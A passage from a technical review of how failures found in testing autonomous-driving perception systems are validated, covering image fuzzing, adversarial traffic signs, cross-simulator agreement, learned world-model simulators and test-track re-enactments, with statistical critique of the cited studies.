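*Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) gives the most detailed check for street scenes. Its tool recolours a car in a real photograph or pastes in a car or a person from another one. The tool also updates the photograph's labels, which then give the expected answer. The researchers ran 150,000 such images through each of five networks that label every pixel. The share of correct pixels fell by at least one percentage point in 1,210 cases, caused by 884 images.

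The three authors then inspected every drop of 5 points or more and a tenth of the smaller ones. A drop counted as a false alarm if any of them thought the image could not occur in the real world. For drops of less than 5 points, the false-alarm rate ranged from 11% to 43% across the networks. For drops of 5 to 10 points, it was between 47% and 75% for four of the networks and zero for the fifth. Some of the pasted cars were too small for their position or cast no shadow, and one covered a person walking a dog.

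A search for errors also selects for invalid images, so it makes sense that the most dramatic failures were often the least trustworthy. Suppose that 5% of a tool's images are invalid, and that the detector fails on half of those but on only 1% of the valid ones. Out of 10,000 images, the 500 invalid ones cause 250 failures and the 9,500 valid ones cause 95, so about 72% of the reported failures are false.

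A validity check on all generated images can therefore make the failures seem more valid than they are. *DILLEMA* (2025), which alters photographs with language and image-generation models, reports that 299 of 300 images kept their label. The 300 were a random sample of all the images generated, so the figure doesn't apply to the ones that caused failures. In a separate check of driving scenes, the pedestrians were still present after editing in 11 of 13 cases (84.6%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 98%. In a test of the braking camera, each pedestrian lost in editing could be wrongly counted as one the camera missed.

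Woodlief and colleagues consider their tool's false alarms tolerable because a person can reject an impossible image in a few seconds and the tool produced only a few hundred images to inspect. False alarms do more damage when nobody checks the images, such as when a team compares two detectors by their raw failure counts or retrains on the images with the wrong labels.

### Collisions that nobody could have avoided

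In whole-car tests, a crash that no driver could have prevented is the equivalent of an invalid image. A stopping-distance check can remove such scenes before a test, while Dynasto applies its safe-distance rule after each crash. Dynasto also discards crashes in which the other car rear-ended the car under test. Humeniuk and colleagues took the scenarios from ISO 34502, a standard for testing automated vehicles on highways.

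The filter also affects what a search learns. In experiments by Humeniuk and colleagues, an earlier reinforcement learner rewarded for every crash found fewer valid failures than an evolutionary search that planned all its moves in advance. They think this is probably because the learner's reward did not distinguish valid crashes from invalid ones.

Whether a crash is the tested car's fault depends on how quickly the car should react. At 20 metres per second, raising Dynasto's reaction time from 0.2 seconds to one second would widen the safe gap from 9 metres to 25. If another car cuts in 15 metres ahead and the two crash, the tested car is therefore at fault with the shorter reaction time, but the crash is unavoidable with the longer one.

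Dynasto's cars receive exact positions, so a short reaction time is reasonable. A camera-based car also needs time to recognise what has cut in, and that delay is part of what the team is testing. If the team used the car's own delay in the formula, a slower detector would have more of its crashes excused. A fairer allowance would be the time a good detector needs.

### When a wrong output changes what the car does

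Many real detector errors have no effect on the car. *DeepManeuver* (von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum, 2023) gives two reasons why one wrong output from a steering network is unlikely to divert a vehicle for long. The vehicle limits how much the steering angle can change at once, and the network processes dozens of images a second, so later outputs soon replace the bad one. Systems with a separate detector usually also have a tracker, which can keep track of an object when the detector misses it for a few frames.

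Pham and colleagues tested Apollo on 300 five-second scenes, with lidar and camera combined. Each scene contained one to three obstacles. In half of the scenes, Apollo missed at least 40% of the obstacles in an average frame. It typically detected cars in 80% of frames but pedestrians in only 30%.

From the 1,200 scenes across all their experiments, the team selected those with missed or phantom obstacles close to the car's path and let them run for 45 seconds. Eleven ended badly, eight of them in collisions. Those eleven are less than 1% of all the scenes, but the true share may be higher because the team did not run the others that long.

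In one of the collisions, Apollo never detected a deer crossing the road. There was no crash when a pedestrian of normal height replaced the deer. In another, it detected a pedestrian in only 45% of frames over four seconds, then in every frame for the last half second, which was too late to stop. The same intermittent detection would have been harmless if the pedestrian had been further away. Apollo's planner also contributed to some collisions by choosing a path very close to a pedestrian, which can be dangerous even when the detector works.

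These results suggest that testing the model alone can be too pessimistic, but it can also miss failures. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Haq, Shin and colleagues (2020) tested networks that steer directly from images, both offline, on fixed sets of images, and online, driving a simulated car. Large offline errors always led to serious safety violations online, but many online violations occurred without a large offline error.

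Small errors can add up in a closed loop. A one-degree heading error looks negligible in a single image, but it moves the car 1.7 metres sideways over 100 metres if nothing corrects it. In a follow-up study, Haq and colleagues found no situation in which offline testing was as accurate as online testing at finding safety violations.

### Altered stop signs and commercial cars

Research on adversarial objects, which people deliberately alter to fool a detector, has had the same problem of judging the component alone. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) used a complete driving system to test representative earlier designs for hiding stop signs from a detector. None of the designs made the system break a traffic rule.

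Despite that result, the detector's weakness could still cause harm. The earlier designs ignored how the car moves and how large the sign appears as it approaches. When the team took the whole system into account, the rate of violations rose by around 70%. A test that reuses component-level examples may therefore miss failures that a search aimed at the whole system could find.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attack designs on commercial cars. Some designs worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but they did not generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than the academic results had suggested.

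The likely reason, according to the study, is that commercial systems commonly keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it. Suppose an altered sign fools the recogniser in 90% of frames, and the car sees it in 30 frames. If the frames are independent, the chance that the car misses the sign in all of them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Memory has the opposite effect on false signs. If the recogniser accepts a false sign in only 10% of frames, and one recognition is enough, the car has about a 96% chance of registering it over the same 30 frames. Ranking these two problems by the component's error rate per frame would therefore put them in the wrong order.

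### Perception that scores well and still causes a crash

A detector can also make errors that look trivial on its own tests but cause a collision. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for such errors directly. They left the camera images alone and altered the list of detected vehicles that reaches the planner. Their aim was to find the highest perception score α at which the car still breaks a driving rule:

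maximise α, subject to score(errors) > α and the run ending in a violation.

The search starts by hiding one vehicle from the planner for the whole run. If this causes a collision, the search shortens the gap in detection until the collision only just happens. It then restores detections at random and adds small errors in position and angle, keeping each change that raises the score and still ends in a collision. One score it can maximise is the standard measure for the nuScenes recordings. Another also penalises long gaps in detection, and the table shows the errors the search found when maximising that one.

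| Manoeuvre | Missed detections | Average position error |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car in lane | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m |
| Following a car that overtakes | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m |
| Overtaking a stationary car | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m |
| Turning right at a junction | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m |
| Turning left across traffic | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m |

On the left turn, a single missed detection and position errors of about 12 centimetres were enough to cause a failure. Most of the errors the search found scored above the 99th percentile of results from BEVFusion, a leading detector, on real recordings. A team that accepted detectors on this score would have passed a detector that made these errors. Failures were harder to cause in lane following, perhaps because the car only had to adjust its speed.

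Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 runs per scenario with randomly drawn, typical errors. A hundred runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%.

We don't know how often such errors would occur on the road. They were fairly likely under a statistical model of BEVFusion's mistakes, but that likelihood applies to individual sequences of errors, and the risk depends on how many similar sequences also cause a crash. When the team changed the errors slightly at random, most of the collisions disappeared, so the dangerous sequences are fairly isolated. The team also didn't look for a real scene that would make the detector produce these errors. The study is better evidence about the planner's weaknesses and the score than about the danger to other road users.

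### Choosing where to search

Searching for failures in the detector alone is fast. At a tenth of a second per image, testing 10,000 images takes 17 minutes, while 10,000 whole-car simulations at six minutes each would take about 42 days on one machine. But the detector search will find many errors that don't cause driving failures, and it can miss small, badly timed ones that do. Whole-car search avoids both problems but takes much longer, and it can have difficulty finding failures when the car's behaviour doesn't show that the detector is close to failing.

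A team can combine searches on the detector with whole-system tests if it starts with the planner. A search like that of Sadeghi and colleagues shows which perception errors the planner can't handle, for example a short gap in detection just before a left turn. The team can then search for scenes in which the detector makes those errors, and test the best candidates on the whole system. Confirming 100 of them would take ten hours. The team would have to repeat the planner search whenever the planner changed, because a new planner might not handle errors that the old one did.

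Any such filter will also discard some scenes that would have ended in a crash. For example, nobody knows what would have happened in the scenes that Pham and colleagues chose not to run past five seconds. Running a random sample of the rejected scenes to the end would give an estimate of how many collisions the filter misses.

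## Repeating the search in a second simulator

A simulated car can crash because of a fault in the simulator. Suppose a simulator draws fog wrongly when the sun is less than 5 degrees above the horizon, so pedestrians fade from the camera image too early. The braking system fails to detect them, the car hits them, and the oracle records a collision that would not happen on a road.

Guided search makes this problem worse because the program is rewarded for a low score whatever the cause. If the faulty scenes make up 0.1% of the search space, 1,000 random tests will include about one of them. An evolutionary search that finds one will use it as a parent, and later generations will fill up with fog and low suns. Invalid images pile up for the same reason, and although people can often spot those easily, they would struggle to notice a tyre with slightly too little grip.

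One remedy is to rerun the failing scene in a simulator built by different people with different software. Two independent simulators are unlikely to have the same fault in the same place, so a failure that recurs is more likely to come from the car than from the simulator.

### The same scenes in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the same evolutionary search in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians but does not brake. The search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed on a plain, straight road. In each simulator, 40 searches of 150 minutes each produced 400 dangerous scenes, in which the car hit the pedestrian or came within a metre or half a second of doing so.

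PeVi missed the pedestrian in similar numbers of scenes from the two simulators, 229 from PreScan and 236 from Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues then ran each scene in the other simulator.

| Scenes in which PeVi missed the pedestrian | Missed again | Still dangerous, but detected | No longer dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 229 from PreScan, rerun in Pro-SiVIC | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| 236 from Pro-SiVIC, rerun in PreScan | 212 | 0 | 24 |

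A team that started in Pro-SiVIC would have confirmed 90% of its failures, while a team that started in PreScan would have confirmed only 34%. We can't tell from these figures which simulator is closer to a real road.

Most of the failures that did not recur in Pro-SiVIC had little to do with perception. 106 scenes were dangerous in PreScan but harmless in Pro-SiVIC, and PeVi cannot have caused that change because it never brakes. The simulators must have moved the car or the pedestrian differently from the same starting values. In scenes that were dangerous in both simulators, PeVi missed the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC 63% of the time if it had missed them in PreScan, and 25% of the time if it had detected them. A miss in PreScan therefore made a miss in Pro-SiVIC more likely, but did not reliably predict one.

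The misses also seemed to have different causes in the two simulators. In PreScan, they were mostly associated with car speeds above 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC they were mostly associated with the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only pattern common to both was that PeVi failed in every scene where the car was going at least 72 km/h.

### Simulators that disagree with themselves

A failure can also vanish when a team reruns it in the same simulator. Many simulators cannot replay a scene exactly, although this is possible in principle. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrent processes as possible causes.

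Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites an experiment by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning that identical tests could give different results. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) sets a limit on acceptable variation, then repeats the same scenes at a T-junction under different settings to see what makes the paths of cars and pedestrians vary.

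A search tends to collect flaky results. Suppose each of 1,000 scenes fails in 1% of runs because of a timing glitch. A search that runs each scene once will report about ten failures, and nearly all of those scenes will pass if rerun once.

It makes sense to repeat a failure in its original simulator before trying another, because a scene that fails in only 70% of repeat runs would fail only 70% of the time even in a perfect copy of that simulator. Borg and colleagues ran each Pro-SiVIC scene 20 times and used the most common result, because about a fifth of the simulator's messages were not reaching PeVi.

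### Counting only the failures that simulators share

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) scored tests partly on agreement between simulators. They used two simulators with different physics engines, BeamNG and Udacity, to predict failures in a third, which closely models a small electric car, the Donkey Car. They tested three networks that steer from camera images, training each once on plain simulator images and once on images altered to look real, which gave six cases. They generated 10,260 tests in all.

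The method groups roads by their number of bends and their sharpest curve. For each group, it multiplies the share of tests that failed in BeamNG by the share that failed in Udacity. In one group of roads with three bends, the car left the road in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the product was zero. The simulated Donkey Car then drove all the roads in that group safely.

In four of the six cases, the product predicted the Donkey Car's failures better than either simulator did alone, but the gain over the better simulator was small. On the study's measure, where 1 is perfect, the product averaged 0.60 across the six cases, compared with 0.58 for BeamNG and 0.50 for Udacity. Combining the simulators mainly protects a team against choosing the worse one, because teams usually don't know which one that is.

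A later method, described in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), uses several simulators during the search instead of comparing their results afterwards. On average, 70% of the failures it found were valid, compared with 65% for Biagiola and colleagues' method and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

Requiring the simulators to agree also discards real failures. If only one of them models glare from a wet road, the product is zero for every failure that depends on that glare.

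### Searching cheaply and confirming in detail

Running everything in two detailed simulators is expensive. Multi-fidelity search looks for candidates in a cheap, simplified simulator and confirms them in a detailed one, as the winning drone-test generator did. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, do this with a training method called the backward algorithm, which works from the end of a recorded failure towards its beginning:

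1. Run adaptive stress testing in the cheap simulator until it causes a collision, and record the disturbances that led to it, such as the pedestrian's movements and the sensor errors.
2. Convert the recording for the detailed simulator. If the cheap simulator moves in steps of 0.5 seconds and the detailed one in steps of 0.1, for example, repeat each disturbance five times.
3. Start the detailed simulator ten steps before the end of the recording, and train a neural network to choose disturbances that cause a collision from there. The network can depart from the recording, which lets it adjust to differences between the simulators.
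4. Whenever the network causes a collision, move the starting point four steps earlier. Continue until it can cause one from the beginning of the scene.
5. If the network reaches a training limit without causing a collision, move the starting point back anyway. After five such moves in a row, discard the candidate as a product of the cheap simulator.

The early training runs are short because they begin just before the crash, so the method can often discard a false candidate with little computation. Koren and colleagues tested the method on a simple rule-based car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The table shows how many simulation steps each search needed to find a failure.

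| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Cheap steps | Detailed steps, starting from the cheap failure | Detailed steps, searching directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| All quantities rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No tracker to smooth noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| No lidar processing | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

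Whether this saves time depends on the relative speeds of the simulators. Without the tracker, the search used 112,000 steps in the simpler simulator to save 26,200 in the detailed one, so the simpler simulator has to be at least 4.3 times faster per step to save time overall. This is easy to achieve when the detailed simulator is slow. In Nvidia's DriveSim, the method found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours, or about nine seconds per step. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four and a half days.

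These results don't test the rule for discarding candidates, because every reported candidate led to a failure in the detailed simulator. Reusing the network trained in the simpler simulator often sped up the search. In the tracker test, it cut the number of steps in the detailed simulator from 18,600 to 2,750. But in other trials the reused network found no failure where a new one did. A team that relied on the reused network would have dismissed a real failure, which is some reason to worry about the rule.

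Koren and colleagues acknowledge that some failures in the detailed simulator may have no close counterpart in the simpler one, and that starting from the simpler simulator's failures could make these harder to find. This is a serious limitation for perception, because a search in a simulator that produces no camera images cannot find a failure caused by reflective clothing. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, pass information in both directions, so that results from the detailed simulator correct what the search has learned in the simpler one. They also reduce the reward for failures that the search can already cause. So far they have demonstrated the method only on a four-by-four grid with puddles.

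### Predicting when two simulators will agree

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) choose a simulator for each scene. They ran 592 scenes in both a fast simulator and a detailed one, and trained classifiers to predict from a scene's settings whether the two results would match. During the search, a scene runs in the fast simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, and in the detailed one otherwise.

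The table shows the average number of failures per search, counting only those that the detailed simulator confirmed. All the methods had the same amount of time for a given test.

| Test | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Another car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Highway lane change | 6 | 16 | 44 |

Searches using only the simpler simulator ran about 610 cut-in tests each but found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. SimFusion found more failures than searches using only the detailed simulator, with 31% fewer runs of the detailed simulator.

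Most of the improvement seems to come from mixing the simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier. SimFusion found only 22% more lane-change failures than a version that picked the simulator at random. By that figure, the random version would have found about 36 per search, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone.

The study also shows that an overall agreement rate can be misleading. The two simulators gave the same result for 78.5% of scenes in the braking and cut-in tests and for 62.3% in the lane-change test, but the car passed in almost all of these scenes. Only 6.5% to 25.4% of the failures in one simulator were also failures in the other, depending on the test and on which simulator came first.

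By the study's own percentages, this is no better than chance. In the braking and cut-in tests, one simulator recorded failures in about 18% of scenes and the other in about 7%. If their results were completely unrelated, they would still agree on

0.82 × 0.93 + 0.18 × 0.07 ≈ 0.78,

or about 78% of scenes. The corresponding figure for lane changes is about 67%, slightly more than the simulators achieved.

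Checking only the reported failures would also miss scenes that pass in the simpler simulator but fail in the detailed one. Sorokin and colleagues sampled scenes that had passed in the simpler simulator and had never been run in the detailed one. When they ran these scenes in the detailed simulator, 20% of the braking scenes and 16% of the lane changes failed.

### Simulators that are learned models

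Hidden failures are a particular concern when the simulator is a neural network. A video world model, for example, takes an image and a series of actions and generates a video of what happens next. Robotics teams want to use these models to evaluate robot controllers, and companies such as Waymo use learned simulators for driving. *GigaWorld-1* studies what makes a world model reliable enough to evaluate robot controllers, using more than 324,000 simulated runs paired with runs on real robots.

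*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models against 335 recordings of robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each model received the first image of a recording and the exact movements that followed, and had to generate the rest of the video. In one example, the real gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the generated video showed a successful grasp.

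The benchmark scores whether each attempt ends in the right physical state, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper". On one robot, the best model scored 73 out of 100 over the first 30 seconds and 60 over complete recordings, which last about two minutes. The other four models tested on that robot scored between 33 and 42 on complete recordings.

The videos can still look convincing, because the models are much better at moving the robot's arm than at predicting what happens to the objects. In the first 30 seconds, Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 89 for the position of the arm and 45 for the position of the objects.

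The models also sometimes show a failure where the real robot succeeded. In one video, a drawer that the robot had closed stayed open. The main scores combine both kinds of error, so they don't give the rate at which a model turns a miss into a success. But a bias towards success is plausible if most of the training recordings show successful attempts. Duan and colleagues made sure that about 20% of the attempts in their training data were failed or clumsy, so that models would not learn to associate every action with success. Recordings of ordinary driving contain very few crashes, so a driving simulator trained on them could develop the same bias.

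A bias toward safe outcomes is worse for a failure search than a tendency to invent crashes. A team can replay an invented crash elsewhere and discard it, but a crash that the model turns into a safe stop never reaches the list of failures. Near misses may also look like comfortable passes, which removes the signal that guides the search.

Suppose a search would have a detection power of 0.9 in a perfect simulator, but the learned simulator turns 80% of the kinds of failure into successes. The power then falls to 0.18. If the team thought there was a 0.5 probability that a failure existed, a search that found nothing would lower it only to about 0.45.

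### A realism score of 99.7%

Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks, says its learned simulator is accurate enough to provide evidence of safety. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, gives the simulator a score of 99.7%. Urtasun, who founded the company, calculates it by recreating real drives in the simulator, running the same driving software and comparing the truck's two paths:

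realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

In TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun says that when a truck advances 30 metres, the simulator can predict where everything will be to within 10 centimetres. That is an error of about 0.3%, which gives the score of 99.7%.

Comparing paired drives is a sound approach because comparing totals can hide differences, as it did for PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Urtasun points out that a truck could brake hard equally often in simulation and on the real road for different reasons, such as phantom pedestrians in the simulator and pieces of tyre on the road.

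However, a small percentage error can be a large distance. Waabi compares drives in snippets of about 20 seconds, in which a truck travelling at 30 metres per second covers 600 metres. If the error grows in proportion to distance, 0.3% is 1.8 metres, which could determine whether the truck stops in front of a pedestrian or hits them.

Waabi also describes the score as an average, and an average can hide rare but serious errors. If 999 snippets score 99.8% and one scores zero, the average is still 99.7%. That one snippet could be the only one in which the real truck nearly crashed. The examples in Urtasun's post are lane changes, merges and an exit, which are not the kinds of scene a failure search would look for.

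The score compares the truck's path but not what its perception system detected. A real truck might miss a pedestrian on the hard shoulder while the simulated one detects them, and both would drive straight on. The difference would matter only when a search moved the pedestrian into the road. In the article TTNews carried, Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the self-driving company Wayve, called the match a strong result but said its significance was unclear without technical details.

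### What agreement can establish

If two simulators have independent faults, their agreement is good evidence that a failure is real. Suppose 10 out of 100 scenes would make the real car fail. Each simulator reproduces 80% of these failures and wrongly shows the car failing in 5% of the 90 harmless scenes. On average, one simulator reports 8 real failures and 4.5 false ones, so 64% of its reports are correct. Both simulators together report 6.4 real failures and about 0.2 false ones, so 97% of the shared reports are correct.

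Now suppose that half of each simulator's false failures come from a simplification that both use, such as pedestrians who never hesitate before stepping into the road. About 2.3 false failures then appear in both simulators, and only 73% of the shared reports are correct, so most of the benefit of the second simulator is lost.

Teams can reduce this overlap by choosing simulators with different physics engines and sensor models, as Biagiola and colleagues did. Learned simulators should also have different training data, since two models trained on the same uneventful drives may both predict a safe stop where the car would crash.

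Omissions that both simulators share are harder to detect. If neither models dirt on the camera lens, neither will show the crashes that dirt would cause, and nor will a third simulator that leaves it out. Their results would agree on those scenes, so the team would have no reason to look further. To find an error that all its simulators share, the team has to compare them with something outside simulation.

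## Re-enacting found failures with physical machines

The most direct way to check a simulated failure is to set up the same scene with real objects and send the real machine through it. If the braking car hits a pedestrian in simulated low sun, the team can wait for a low sun, put a dummy on a track and drive the car towards it. Sometimes the car fails in simulation but passes on the track, which is a false alarm, or fails only on the track, which is a missed failure.

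Researchers rarely compare test verdicts in this way. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. Many compared images or vehicle speeds, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. According to the review, making one part of a simulation more realistic does not establish that simulated and physical tests will give the same verdict.

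### Simulated failures on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, re-enacted failures from a simulator with a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ which had lidar and ran a 2019 version of Apollo. The team built a detailed virtual copy of a Californian test track and had the simulated car turn right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed. The pedestrian walked at 1 metre per second, hesitated partway and then walked on. The test program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated.

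A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The car's centre is 2.1 metres from its front bumper but 0.95 metres from its side. A run could therefore count as unsafe when the pedestrian was 1.5 metres from the side of the car, which people would not normally call a near miss.

The program drew 1,294 tests at random from fixed distributions rather than using a guided search. About 2% of them, or roughly 26, were unsafe. The team then plotted the results, picked seven cases by hand and ran each two to five times on the track.

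| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe neighbours | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator's results were clearly informative about what happened on the track. If the two were unrelated, there would be less than a 1% chance that the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation would include at least five of the six unsafe runs. How often simulated failures recur on the track is much less certain. Five of the eight runs were unsafe (62.5%), but the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 91%, and even that is calculated as if repeated runs of the same two cases were independent.

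We can't tell from the study how many failures the simulator missed. Almost 1,270 tests were safe in simulation, and the team ran only five of them on the track. If just 1% of those tests would be unsafe on the track, the simulator missed about 13 failures, nearly as many as the 16 we would expect from the 26 tests that were unsafe in simulation. The five track runs used the safest cases, and even five safe runs in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

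Equipment also affected which cases the team re-enacted. The simulator had produced a second group of unsafe tests, in which the pedestrian set off late, but the team found these harder to reproduce and left them out. The dummy stood on a motorised platform that could not start automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. Setup took about eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

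Results varied a lot between runs of the same case. In one case, the simulated car stayed at least 4.78 metres from the pedestrian, but the minimum distance on the track ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 metres over five runs. Starting the pedestrian dummy by hand explains some of this variation. To see how much remained, Fremont and colleagues took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They measured the worst mismatch in position or timing between paths. The real car's path differed from the simulated ones by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while the repeated simulations differed from one another by only about 1 to 4. The team concluded that the simulator was good enough to suggest track tests but not to guarantee anything about the real car.

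The team replayed Apollo's records of the six unsafe runs and attributed only one to a perception failure. In that run, the only one in which the car hit the dummy, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The team attributed four of the other runs to the planner, which kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking, and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk.

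A case can also be unsafe in simulation and on the track for different reasons. The collision came from one of the two cases that had been unsafe in simulation. The other unsafe track run of that case was a planning failure, so at least one of the two runs probably had a different cause from the simulated failure. The 62.5% is the share of runs in which the car came too close again, and the share that repeated the same fault may be lower.

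### Corrupted images on a small car

Small vehicles make it practical to run hundreds of physical tests. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a 1:16 scale Donkey Car on an 11-metre track, along with virtual copies of both. They tested three networks that steer from camera images. In normal conditions, each network drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

The team then altered the camera images while the car was driving. They tested three networks with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths, which gave 285 settings. Another 36 settings used adversarial patterns, which the team computed from a network's training images to push its steering to one side. The car drove one lap in simulation and one in reality for each setting. Each lap received a severity score, from 0 for a lap without failure to 15 for leaving the track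 for good in the first sector.

| Change to the images | Settings | Same severity | Worse in reality | Worse in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 285 | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| Adversarial pattern | 36 | 56% | 0% | 44% |

The 58% includes laps that were safe in both simulation and reality and leaves out failures that occurred in both but differed in severity, so it is not the share of failures that transferred. The simulator looks better if we count only whether the car left the track. With corrupted images, the simulated car failed in 197 settings and the real one in 206. The study's totals differ slightly from table to table, but they imply that about nine in ten of the simulated failures recurred on the real car. However, the real car failed in 72% of all the settings, so most of the simulated failures would have recurred even if the simulator's results had been random.

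Passing in simulation was less reliable. Of 86 laps that were safe in simulation, 25 had a counterpart on the real track that failed.

The overall figures also don't show the large differences between types of corruption. The following numbers of safe laps are totals for the three networks.

| Corruption | Laps in each setting | Safe in simulation | Safe in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
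| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |

The real car did worse than the simulated one with changes in lighting and with blur, but slightly better with everything else. One possible reason is that images from a moving camera in a real room already contain some blur and uneven light, and the artificial corruption adds to this. The adversarial patterns were weaker in reality, perhaps for a related reason. One network failed in eight of its 12 adversarial settings in simulation but in none in reality. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images vary too much for a finely tuned pattern to work reliably.

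They conclude that developers can test adversarial attacks in simulation alone, since no attack was worse in reality than in simulation. That conclusion seems too strong for 36 settings and one kind of attack. Testing only in simulation would also leave developers with many false alarms to fix.

Two features of the experiment make the differences hard to interpret. First, the team trained one copy of each network on simulated images for the virtual car and another on real images for the physical car. A mismatch can therefore arise because the two copies learned different things, even if the simulator is accurate. Second, software added the fog and blur to the images after the camera had taken them. The experiment therefore tests whether a car reacts the same way to the same artificial fog in both settings, but not whether simulated fog looks like real fog, which the team with the braking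 camera needs to know.

### Precision and recall of a simulator

We can score a simulator as a diagnostic test for physical failures by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of simulated failures that recur physically, and recall is the share of physical failures that also occur in simulation. A simulator with high precision and low recall produces few false alarms but misses many physical failures.

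*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) provides the numbers needed to calculate both. The team tested a small rover that uses a camera and a neural network to follow a track marked with tape. An evolutionary search looked for patterns of up to ten small noisy circles that would disturb the rover's steering. It scored each pattern by how much it changed the network's output on 51 representative images and by how few pixels it altered. The search was guided towards the parts of the image that affected the steering most. In a simulator, a median of 70% of the patterns from each guided search made the rover leave the track, compared with 54% for an unguided search. Both methods ran for 1,000 iterations, but the guided one took about 58% longer.

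The team chose 60 of the 600 patterns, 30 that had caused a failure in simulation and 30 that had not. They ran each of the 60 once on the real rover and compared the result with each of two simulator runs, which gave 120 comparisons.

| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 | 59 |
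| Total | 86 | 34 | 120 |

The two measures are

precision = 58 / (58 + 3) = 0.95,

recall = 58 / (58 + 28) = 0.67.

The real rover failed in 86 of the 120 comparisons (72%), so picking patterns at random would have given a precision of about 0.72. A simulated failure raised the probability of a physical failure from 72% to 95%, which is useful but less impressive than a precision of 0.95 seems on its own. When the simulated rover stayed on the track, the real one still failed in 28 of 59 comparisons (47%), so an engineer who cleared patterns on that basis would have been wrong almost half the time.

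Recall also depends on which tests the team selects. Half of the 60 patterns were failures in simulation, compared with about 70% of the full set. If the same real-world failure rates held for the full set, the real rover would fail on 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.47, or about 81% of the patterns, and recall would rise to about 0.82 without any improvement in the simulator. Recall falls when nearly every scene passes in simulation, as in the pedestrian-crossing tests. Even if only a small share of those passes are failures in reality, they can outnumber the failures that the simulator finds.

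The 120 comparisons also provide less evidence than 120 independent ones would, because they use only 60 physical runs, each counted twice. If the real rover left the track once by bad luck, that failure appears in two comparisons. The double counting also affects the reported correlation of 0.62 between how early patterns failed in simulation and how early they failed in reality. Only 27 patterns caused failures in both settings, but the published p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ fits 58 data points. With 27, the p-value would be about 0.0006, so the correlation is still unlikely to be due to chance.

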